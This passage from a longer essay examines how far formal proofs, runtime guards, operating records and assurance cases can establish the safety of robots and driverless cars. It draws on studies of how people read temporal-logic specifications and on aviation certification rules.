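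Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that the foundation model should supply scene descriptions and suggestions under written contracts, with a monitor and a verified safe controller ready to take over. They advise engineers against trying to make the model the part everyone relies on. A contract might list the light, sensor quality and response time under which a detector should work. It would also require the detector to report "unknown" when it is unsure. They add that a written contract doesn't guarantee that a learned component will keep it. Their paper is an agenda, and no experiment yet shows how well the whole arrangement works.

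### Keeping faults in their compartment

Most responses to these problems rely on containment. If nobody can prove the camera software correct, engineers can try to keep its faults from affecting anything else. A guard like *VeriPhy*'s contains bad decisions, and Platzer describes the same idea for learned controllers as a "verified safety sandbox". But *VeriPhy* depends on the assumption that faulty programs can't overwrite the guard's memory.

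The seL4 kernel can justify that assumption. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what memory each program may use and which other programs it may communicate with. The developers of seL4 have machine-checked proofs that its code conforms to a formal specification, and that a correctly configured system keeps programs from changing data they have no permission to change. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter so that seL4 separated the critical programs from unverified ones, including an ordinary Linux system. Professional attackers were then given access to the Linux compartment. They could do damage there, but they did not break out of it or take control of the flight.

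This is impressive because the engineers had not verified most of the helicopter's software, only the isolation between components and a few critical components. It is still a test, and other attackers with more time might have succeeded, but the proof gives a reason to think that one whole class of attacks would fail.

The proofs of seL4 also assume that the hardware works as its manual describes and that some low-level code, including the code that starts the system, is correct. Devices that can write directly into memory need separate restrictions, because their data doesn't pass through the kernel. If a faulty driver set the camera to store its pictures where the guard keeps its data, the kernel's checks would not stop it. Somebody also has to configure the compartments correctly, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given, even if they are wrong.

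For the robot on its track, with a proved guard in a compartment of its own, containment would work out roughly like this:

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| The camera software tries to overwrite the guard's memory | The kernel prevents it |
| The route planner gets stuck and uses all the processor time it can | The guard still runs on time, if the engineers reserved time for it |
| The learned controller orders full throttle close to an obstacle | The guard replaces the order with braking |
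| The camera software crashes | The other programs continue, but the guard gets no new readings and has to stop the robot |
| The detector reports a free track when a pedestrian is 3 metres ahead | The message arrives intact, and the robot accelerates |

In the last case, every program stayed within its permissions. The detector is supposed to send distances to the guard, and it did. A kernel can control who may send a message, but not whether the message is true. A guard can reject an impossible reading, such as an obstacle that jumps 10 metres in a tenth of a second, but a clear track is a possible reading. If the detector were isolated so strictly that it could not influence the guard at all, the robot could not use its readings to avoid obstacles.

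To catch a plausible but wrong reading, the robot needs another source of information about the same thing. A laser scanner can detect a pedestrian who looks like a shadow to a camera, so the guard could brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. The proof would then need only the weaker assumption that at least one sensor detects each obstacle. This is easier to satisfy, but thick fog can make both sensors miss the same obstacle, and every false alarm from either sensor stops the robot.

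## Whether a proof makes behaviour easier to understand

A robot that brakes for a false alarm can puzzle the people around it, who see nothing in its way. Mitsch and colleagues claimed in 2014 that a proof makes a robot's behaviour more understandable, partly because the invariant describes something that is always true of the robot. The invariant doesn't help much here because the model allows the robot to brake at any time. The theorem is therefore compatible with both braking when nothing is there and driving on.

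People may want to understand what a robot will never do, why it did something, or what it will do next. A proved invariant answers the first question. How much it helps with the other two depends on the model and on who is asking.

### What "scrutable" meant

The University of Aberdeen ran the SAsSy project from 2012 to 2016. *SAsSy—scrutable autonomous systems* (Tintarev, Kutlak and colleagues, 2013), which the 2014 argument cites, names four foundations for a scrutable system, and a safety proof isn't one of them. The system needs a suitable way to represent plans, reasoning that people can follow, software that turns logical statements into ordinary sentences, and a way to present all this without overwhelming the user.

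Tintarev and Kutlak (2014), in *SAsSy*, distinguished scrutability from transparency. A system is transparent if users can understand how it reached a decision, and scrutable if they can also tell it that it is wrong. Their demonstration program advises a driver who is delivering a package from Edinburgh to Inverness. It recommends going through Stirling. When the driver asks why not Perth, the program answers that traffic on that route is very slow, and when asked why, it mentions an accident on the bridge. If the driver knows that the road is clear again, they can delete that information, and the program goes back to recommending Perth.

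Users can also make a system worse this way. In another example, the program rules out a bridge with a 10-ton limit because it has recorded the vehicle's weight as 15 tons. The driver can change the weight to 5 tons, which removes this reason for avoiding the bridge even if the new figure is wrong. A proof could be a useful complement here, because the theorem about the robot on its track covers any route planner. A user could overrule the planner without invalidating the proof, as long as they couldn't change the safety limits.

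Tintarev and Kutlak thought that formal models make autonomous systems more opaque, because people without training struggle to follow the models. This seems to contradict the 2014 claim, but their own program also uses formal rules, such as one that a snow-covered road is usually closed unless somebody has ploughed it. The program translates these rules into English before the driver sees them. The disagreement is about whether a formal description helps people directly or only helps a program that explains the system to them.

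### Never, why and next

Suppose the robot with the quick controller is driving at 2 m/s and the nearest obstacle is 10 metres away. According to the invariant, it has enough room to stop. But in the next second it may brake to a standstill after 1 metre, or speed up to 3 m/s and cover 2.5 metres. The model allows both, and everything in between. This freedom made the traceability assumption easier to satisfy, but it also makes the robot harder to predict, because we can learn less from a theorem about the program that is running when the theorem covers many others too.

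The theorem is more informative when the robot has no choice. If the obstacle is 2.2 metres away, the model allows only full braking, so it predicts and explains the braking. Most of the time, though, a robot has several options, and people need its actual plan or some other forecast to know which one it will take. PACTS, a system in Quartey's dissertation, learns skills that produce a forecast along with each movement, for instance that the robot will soon be holding the book. A person or a planning program can then compare the forecast with what happens. These forecasts come from training, and nobody has proved them correct.

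A designer benefits most from a proof, because the safe-distance formula shows how a faster controller or stronger brakes would change the distance the robot must keep. A regulator also needs to know what the robot will never do, and under which conditions.

An operator usually has questions that such a proof doesn't answer. *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*, by Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, describes a SAsSy demonstrator in which a drone has finished taking photographs and is about to fly to airfield B instead of its base. The operator asks why it rejected the base and learns that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. The drone rejected airfield A because visibility there is too low for a visual landing and it detected no instrument landing system for an automatic one. An operator who knows that airfield A has such a system can correct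 the drone's information. A proof that the drone never attempts an unsafe landing would be reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal this mistake.

Bystanders won't read a formula, but someone could restate the theorem for them: "This robot will not hit you while it is moving, provided you move no faster than 1 metre a second." Most people walk faster than that, so a pedestrian would learn mainly that the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The formula includes the same condition, as V, but few people outside the field would notice it there.

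### Reading formal specifications

Researchers often describe formal specifications as interpretable because they are precise, fairly short, and made up of terms with a definite meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made claims of this kind about temporal logic, a family of notations for requirements about time. None had tested whether anyone but its authors could interpret the specifications.

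Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with signal temporal logic. In this notation, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. If F replaces G, z has to be below 1.69 at least once in that period.

The study's 62 participants, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification that restricted blue's moves, and had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win. Suppose a specification requires blue to keep away from red and reach the flag within 20 steps. Blue can meet it and still lose by never bringing the flag home, so the specification is invalid.

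Participants chose between "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet the specification" and "invalid because blue can meet it and still lose". On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error in a safety check, because the checker approves a robot that can fail.

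Some participants saw a case as a formula, others as indented English or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants familiar with them were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that people can read a formal model and see what follows from it, but not against proofs. The participants had to work out by hand whether every permitted run has a certain property, and a proof from a model checker or theorem prover would have given them the answer. Outside a game, though, a prover cannot do the whole task, because what people want from a robot can rarely be defined as exactly as winning. Somebody still has to read the safety property and decide whether it is the right one.

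#### Showing the work

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw routes that met the specification. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid", or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor rejected any route that broke the specification.

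| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without a check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that a monitor checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Without the people who gave up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

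In the group without a check, about a third of the routes broke the specification, which means many people had misread it. But when a specification was invalid, the people who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They apparently understood the rules well enough to find some ways to win but overlooked the ways to lose. One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot wants to get caught and seeing whether the rules prevent it.

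#### Errors in simpler tasks

People also make mistakes when they only have to translate a formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states without clock times. They got the idea at a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. Over two years they questioned 90 students, another 57 students, 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, and finally 11 students who thought aloud.

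The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also decided whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states. Greenman and colleagues found errors in all three tasks, most often in translating English into formulas. The researchers who took part made errors similar to the students'.

Siu and colleagues mention the word "until", for example, among the common misconceptions. In linear temporal logic, "the robot stays in its dock until the door opens" is true only if the door eventually opens. If the door stays shut forever and the robot waits forever, the formula is false, although most English speakers would say the robot had done as it was told.

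An engineer who makes such a mistake while writing a safety property may get a correct proof of the wrong thing. A regulator who only has to read the property is somewhat better off, because participants made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But experiments with Z, an older specification language, suggest that formulas are harder to read when their subject is familiar. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of these experiments, trained computer scientists tended to fall back on everyday reasoning when formulas referred to things in the real world. Formulas about robots nearly always refer to such things, so people reading them may do the same.

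The robot theorem uses a different notation from all of these, and its safety property is much shorter than the specifications in the capture-the-flag games, so readers may well find it easier. None of these experiments tested a deployed robot or compared people who had a proof with people who had none, so they don't directly test the 2014 claim. Researchers could do that by showing two groups the same robot, giving only one group the theorem and its conditions in plain words, and asking both what the robot will do in new situations. Some situations should be ones the theorem doesn't cover, such as a wet floor, to see whether the proof misleads people there.

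### Diagrams, translations and concrete failures

Mitsch and colleagues didn't expect everyone to read formulas, so their tools can also display a model in UML, a standard notation for drawing software as boxes and arrows. They cite controlled experiments by Razali, Snook and Poppleton (2007) as evidence that UML can make formal notations easier to understand. The diagram of the robot's controller clearly shows its three options (accelerate if it is safe, brake, or stay put). But the condition for "safe" is still a long formula, which the diagram doesn't explain. Decision trees didn't make Siu and colleagues' participants more accurate either. A diagram may help people see what a model contains without helping them work out everything it allows.

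Translating formal statements into English has a similar limit. Hurley and colleagues left translations out of their experiment because earlier studies had found that English versions encourage people to reason as they do in conversation, where they normally ignore odd cases.

Language models can now translate between English and formulas in both directions, which adds the risk that the two don't match. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) addresses this for translations from English into signal temporal logic. It points out that even a clear requirement can become a wrong formula, so it adds a step after the translation that compares the formula's meaning with what the user intended. The user's original requirement may also need changing. This should catch many errors like the one with "until", but someone who has approved a formula may still not realise what else it permits.

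Examples of what could go wrong probably make behaviour easier to understand than a proof does. A failed proof can supply them, and in KeYmaera it also shows the engineer which part of the model caused the failure. Suppose somebody forgets that obstacles can move, and lets the robot accelerate whenever it is at least 1.31 metres away from one. The failed proof might produce a case in which the robot is driving at 2 m/s and an obstacle 1.4 metres away is approaching at 1 m/s. The rule allows the robot to accelerate, and half a second later they collide, with the robot still moving at about 1.3 m/s. Somebody who can't read the formula can follow this example and see that the rule doesn't account for moving obstacles.

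Not every counterexample is a real failure. If the invariant for a bouncing ball is too weak, the prover could return a counterexample in which the ball is moving up fast enough to pass its starting height. A dropped ball never gets into that state, so the counterexample shows only that the invariant is too weak. An engineer can learn from it, but it would mislead a regulator.

A successful proof leaves no counterexample to show. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead show people edge cases, meaning runs that only just meet the specification. Signal temporal logic is well suited to this because it can measure the margin by which a run meets a requirement. If a regulator watched the robot on its track stop just as an approaching obstacle reached it, they would notice at once that "never hits anything while it is moving" is weaker than it sounds. The idea is promising, but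 Hurley and colleagues haven't tested it yet.

### The "why did you do that?" button

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype that explains individual actions to a robot's users. It works for rational agents, the decision-making programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The prototype produces an answer like this:

1. While the agent runs, the software records key events, such as a new belief, the choice of a plan, or an action.
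2. When the user asks about an action, the software searches backwards through the record for the plan that contained it.
3. It then looks up why the agent chose that plan: what triggered it, and which beliefs satisfied the plan's conditions.
4. A dictionary written for that robot turns the program's terms into English.

The user can explore an answer further. In one example, a robot lifts some rubble, and the explanation includes the robot's belief that it is at position (5, 5). The user can click on this belief to find out where it came from, for instance the robot's sensors.

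The answer comes from a record of one run and a program whose plans people can read, not from a proof, so the method would work just as well for an agent that nobody had verified. It grew out of tools for finding bugs, so it may even be most useful for agents that sometimes go wrong. Proofs about these agents rely on the same readable program, which is probably why it is easy to confuse explaining an agent's behaviour with proving something about it.

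A proof and a record of the agent's reasoning complement each other, because the record explains what happened on one occasion and the proof establishes what could happen on others. Model checking revealed that the Executive, the aircraft agent, could mix up fuel readings, a fault that did not appear in simulated flights. If it had occurred in a real flight, an investigator could have used a "why" button to trace the route back to the outdated fuel reading.

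A proof can also improve the explanation itself. People who ask why a robot braked often want to know why it didn't do something else. Koeman and colleagues' prototype can't answer such "why not" questions, although the SAsSy demonstrators could answer some. If the record shows that the obstacle was 2.2 metres away, the model shows that full braking was the only option allowed, which a record of the robot's actions can't establish by itself.

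Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, think that agents that can give reasons for their choices are a good source of evidence for the public and for certification bodies. That seems right for the public, but a certification body should want more, because a good reason for one decision is little evidence that the agent will have a good reason for the next.

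There is also little evidence so far that the explanations work. Koeman and colleagues showed some to the developers of a program that guides drones around oil rigs, and the developers thought operators would find them useful. Koeman's team had not yet run a formal evaluation with users.

### When the robot departs from the model

Suppose somebody is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s and, from 2.5 metres away, sees it accelerating towards them at a speed of 2 m/s. If they know the safe-distance formula, they can explain that the robot is accelerating because it still has room to stop, so they keep walking. But if the floor is wet and the brakes have half their usual strength, the robot hits them, whereas somebody who had never heard of the proof might have stepped aside.

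Models can also mislead people about harmless behaviour. The first model of the Care-O-bot left out interruptions, so a resident who had heard about the proof might think the robot was broken when it stopped on its way to the kitchen to announce that the fridge was open.

Explanations from a record are more robust because they describe what the program did even when the model is wrong. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the record will show that the robot accelerated because it believed the track was clear. That explanation is correct even though the belief was false, and it points an investigator to the detector. In a slower task, a user might notice the false belief in time to correct it, as the driver did with the accident on the bridge. The record is less helpful in the case of the wet floor. It shows that the robot accelerated because it had enough room, but it includes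 the assumption about the brakes only if the programmers thought to record it.

A runtime monitor could make explanations from a model safer to use. *ModelPlex* checks whether the robot's last movement fits the model. A robot could offer explanations based on the proof only while these checks succeed. When one fails, the robot could report the failure instead, for example that it is slowing down less than its brakes should allow. On the wet floor, this report would come too late for the person in front of the robot, but the operator would know not to rely on the formula for the rest of the day. The checks would still not detect that the robot had mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow.

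## How much confidence a proof should add

A robot whose model has been proved safe can still hit somebody because of a mistyped plus or minus sign, a wet floor, or a pedestrian it mistakes for a shadow. Whoever decides whether the robot may operate around people has to judge how likely such failures are in total, and how much less likely the proof makes them.

### Adding up the doubts

The argument for the robot's safety needs four premises. If all four are true, the robot is safe in the sense of the theorem, so it can be unsafe only if at least one of them is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for each premise:

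| Premise | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The proof is sound | 0.001 |
| The code does only what the model allows | 0.01 |
| The robot and its surroundings fit the model | 0.05 |
| The unverified parts do what the proof assumes | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.111 |

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real robot. They imply that the safety claim has at most about an 11% chance of being false. A flawless proof would lower that bound only slightly, to 11.0%. Halving the doubt about the surroundings, perhaps by measuring the brakes on more floors, would lower it to 8.6%.

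The bound holds even if the premises depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 0.107, so the sum overestimates it only slightly. If the last two premises always fail together, for example because a wet floor both weakens the brakes and causes camera errors, the chance is at most 0.061.

The doubt of 0.001 is what remains after somebody has proved the theorem, so its small size does not show that the proof hardly matters. Without a proof, the first premise would be that the design is safe in the model, and the evidence for it would be tests and judgement. The dynamic window algorithm was well known for years before a proof attempt exposed its missing margin for reaction time. If the chance of such a design error were 0.2, the bound without a proof would be 0.31. The proof would then have removed more doubt than all the other premises contribute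 together, although improving it further would gain almost nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the "sum of doubts" and no longer recommend it for general use, because it leaves hardly any confidence in a large argument. One of their examples is a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Assessors had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in its three steps. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the bound is useless. Multiplying the confidences gives 22%, which is correct here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The sum is still informative for the robot because there are only four premises and the doubts are small.

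The sum also gives no accident rate. If a premise is false, the robot might hit somebody every day or never.

### A simple channel behind a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to derive a failure rate from a proof. The idea goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when it has to act. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor alone, so the reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand.

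If both channels were complex and each failed on 1 in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to multiply and claim 1 in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same hard ones. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Instead of how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Their argument goes like this:

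1. The pair fails on a demand only if the complex channel fails on it and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a property of the simple channel as a whole and is the same for every demand. If we already know how often the complex channel fails, learning that the simple one is imperfect tells us nothing about whether the complex one will fail this time.
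4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied. The pair's probability of failure per demand is at most p × q, where p is the complex channel's probability of failure and q is the simple channel's probability of imperfection.

With p = 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) and q = 10⁻² (1 in 100), the bound is 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The robot's learned controller can be the complex channel, and a proved guard that overrides it can be the simple one. Suppose the controller alone would hit somebody in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and we are 99% sure that the guard is perfect. The chance of a collision in the next encounter is then at most 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than without the guard.

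That figure is an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the guard always works and a 1% chance that it fails whenever it is needed. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 robots with the same guard, either the guard protects people from all of them or it may protect people from none, so the average is less reassuring for the fleet than for a single encounter.

The value of q is also a judgement. A proof is strong evidence of perfection but not conclusive, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for carefully analysed software, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing them. Fonseca and colleagues found two faults in the specifications of three proved systems, which suggests that even 1 in 100 is optimistic unless the specification is very short. A guard's specification can be short, which is a good reason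 to keep the guard simple.

#### When both channels share something

Step 3 takes p and q as known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates may depend on each other. If the controller fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also lose some confidence in the guard, since the same engineers may have specified it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for everything that could defeat both channels at once, which makes the bound roughly C + p × q. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduces both p and q to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

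A shared sensor can make C much larger. Suppose the controller and the guard use the same object detector, and it misses the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters. In those encounters, neither program brakes. C is then 10⁻³, and the total is slightly higher, about a hundred times the product. Proving the guard's code perfect would barely reduce that total. Giving the guard its own laser scanner helps, but a scanner that sometimes misses people isn't perfect either. Fog can also affect both sensors, so the engineers can't simply multiply the sensors' failure rates.

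The channels' designs can also rest on the same mistaken assumption. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever had the better health rating. The chosen one had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. The same flawed health test therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning. A proof that each program met its requirements would probably not have helped, because the mistake was in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check the safety claims for the whole system, such as those about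 the fuel in each tank, rather than the requirements of individual components.

The second channel can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. A reactor that shuts down for no reason costs money, and a driverless car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Dangerous encounters are rare, but the second channel could raise a false alarm at any point during operation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk from false alarms separately and add it to the risk from missed demands.

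### What operation alone can show

Instead of reasoning about a robot's reliability, we can run it and count the failures. If it fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%, so after n encounters without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. For example, if a robot encounters 3,000 people without hitting one, we can be 95% confident that it hits fewer than 1 in 1,000.

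Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 in this way would take 300,000 encounters without a collision. If the system has a guard that is 99% likely to be perfect and shares nothing with the controller, a similar figure can be supported by about 3,000 encounters in which the controller would not have hit anybody even without the guard. The proof and the other evidence for the guard therefore replace about 297,000 encounters in this example. This may be the clearest way a proof can add confidence, although it depends on the 99% estimate.

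In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, starting from the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test drives alone before they sell the cars.

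Ten years later, Waymo has covered roughly the smaller distance, with passengers on board for much of it. Its driverless cars had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million of these miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

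The evidence is much stronger for injuries than for deaths. At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, people driving 270 million miles would cause about 208 reported injuries but only 3 deaths. A large drop from 208 is easy to distinguish from luck. With 3 deaths expected, even a record of none would barely show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion.

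This record is better evidence about injuries on the road than any proof about a model could be, because it includes conditions that nobody thought to model. But Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones 2025), notes that the statistical argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same objection to Waymo's figures, telling Sataua that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of the 270 million miles. The theorem about the robot on its track still applies to any new version of the controller that respects its limits.

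A crash record also misses dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Neither incident caused a collision or injury, so neither would appear in a crash count. California's regulator still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Similar incidents had already led to restrictions and corrections in May. A proof might have exposed the problem earlier, but only if somebody had included construction sites in the model.

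### Combining the evidence

Engineers usually combine a proof, test results and an operating record in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a strict version in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They break the main claim into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence, and they record separately the conditions under which each step of the argument is valid.

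For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the main claim might be that it never hits anybody while it is moving. One supporting claim could be that its brakes provide at least 1.8 m/s² of deceleration, with 500 test stops as evidence. The tests support this claim only if the test floors are like the floors where the robot will work. Breaking the argument down this way turns the traceability assumption into a list of claims that each need their own evidence.

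The assessors examine such a case in stages:

- They check the logic. The main claim has to follow from the supporting claims and the stated conditions.
- They look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. "The cleaners may wax the floor" is a defeater for the claim about brakes. The engineers have to answer it, for instance with tests on waxed floors, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.
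- They judge whether the remaining risks are small enough, both individually and together. Ten minor warnings from a program that analyses the code may be acceptable when a hundred would not be.
- They may also estimate their confidence in numbers.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the confidence to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Assessors may still have doubts, but they must have examined each one and judged it acceptable. This standard is weaker than certainty, which Smith and Fetzer had good reasons to rule out for physical machines. It is still demanding for a robot in public, because it requires a thorough search for problems that nobody has thought of yet.

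The numbers depend heavily on how the claims are related. Suppose assessors are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three supporting claims. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate very different results for the main claim:

| How the three claims are related | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may be connected in any way | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
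| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | 85% |
| Each is independent evidence against the same problems | 99.7% |

The four premises of the robot argument belong in the first row, because a false one can invalidate the whole argument. A proof and tests of the same piece of code are closer to the last row, because the tests may detect an error that the proof missed. Someone who treated the premises as independent evidence for the same claim would be far too confident.

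The formulas can also give odd results. In another example, testing provides 95% confidence in a claim and an analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two are independent, both are wrong only 0.5% of the time, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure of the independence, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives just under 90%, which is less than the tests provided alone. Extra supporting evidence shouldn't lower confidence in a claim. It does here because the method assigns no confidence to the case in which the two are not independent, although the tests would still count for something. When independence is doubtful, it makes more sense to use the higher of the two original figures, an option that Bloomfield and Rushby also describe.

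Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. Words can also mislead, as when officials planning the United States' Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put the logic and the search for defeaters first, and use numbers mainly to compare options and find weak points. For the robot, even invented figures show that the next month of work should probably go into the brakes and the detector instead of the proof.

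### What certifiers accept

Aviation has the most detailed rules about what a proof may replace. Software for commercial aircraft has to follow a standard called DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 allows developers to replace some tests with formal verification. In *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), Moy and Ledinot explain what they have to show in return:

- **The method is sound.** It must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a page by a company that sells analysis tools, quotes the supplement as refusing to count anything else as formal analysis. A tool that finds many bugs but may miss some can still be useful, but its silence doesn't count as a proof.
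- **The assumptions are justified.** If a proof assumes that a sensor's readings stay within a certain range, the developers have to know this and give reasons for it.
- **The requirements are complete.** They have to specify an output for every possible input. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't find every missing requirement.
- **The result applies to the program that runs.** Developers usually prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code, also known as *object code*. They have to show that what they proved is still true of the object code. Few of them try to certify the whole compiler. Most examine its output and test it on the real hardware.

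Developers can also prove properties of the object code directly. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that they must then establish the same things about the code as before and also have the formal analysis checked.

Airbus has used proofs in this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. Engineers write in logic what each small function should do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. Proving the code takes less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because the tool can repeat a proof automatically after a change. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, including their timing and their behaviour on the hardware.

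This is a sensible division of labour, but it limits how much confidence the proof can add. DO-333 lets a proof reduce the doubt about whether the code meets its requirements, which accounts for 0.01 of the 0.111 in the invented example. Aviation software was already good in this respect. Moy and Ledinot write that since 1992 nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. A proof about code would not have prevented the A340's fuel problem, which was a different kind of failure.

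Adoption has been slow. NASA expected the supplement to need further guidance, so Boeing and Rockwell Collins carried out the project that led to NASA's *DO 333 case studies*. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, called the lack of agreement on how to apply the supplement a major obstacle. One small project tried to check object code for unmanned systems automatically, to avoid what its report, *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives*, calls an "untenable amount of testing".

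Ground robots and learned components are harder to fit into such a scheme. Under DO-333, somebody must be able to write down what each piece of software should do, and nobody can do this for a program that recognises pedestrians. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher, 2018) found no guidelines to help developers choose a formal method for a robot. Regulators often hesitated to recommend one, though some guidance had begun to appear. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires an assurance case but not a formal proof, and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning, but it doesn't require a formal proof either.

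California's conditions for Waymo are also about behaviour. To return to the freeways, the company has to show that its cars can detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to them safely. A proof about the car's decisions could help show that it responds safely, but Waymo will need tests to show that it detects the hazards.

### What people do when they hear about a proof

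Even a well-founded proof can make people less safe if they rely on it too much. Suppose a proved guard cuts the chance of a collision in each encounter by 10%, but people step in front of the robot 20% more often because they have heard about the proof. The number of collisions then rises by 8%.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much people rely on a robot after they are told it was formally verified. *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) called for research on what users think formal verification means. The most relevant results since then are about ordinary software.

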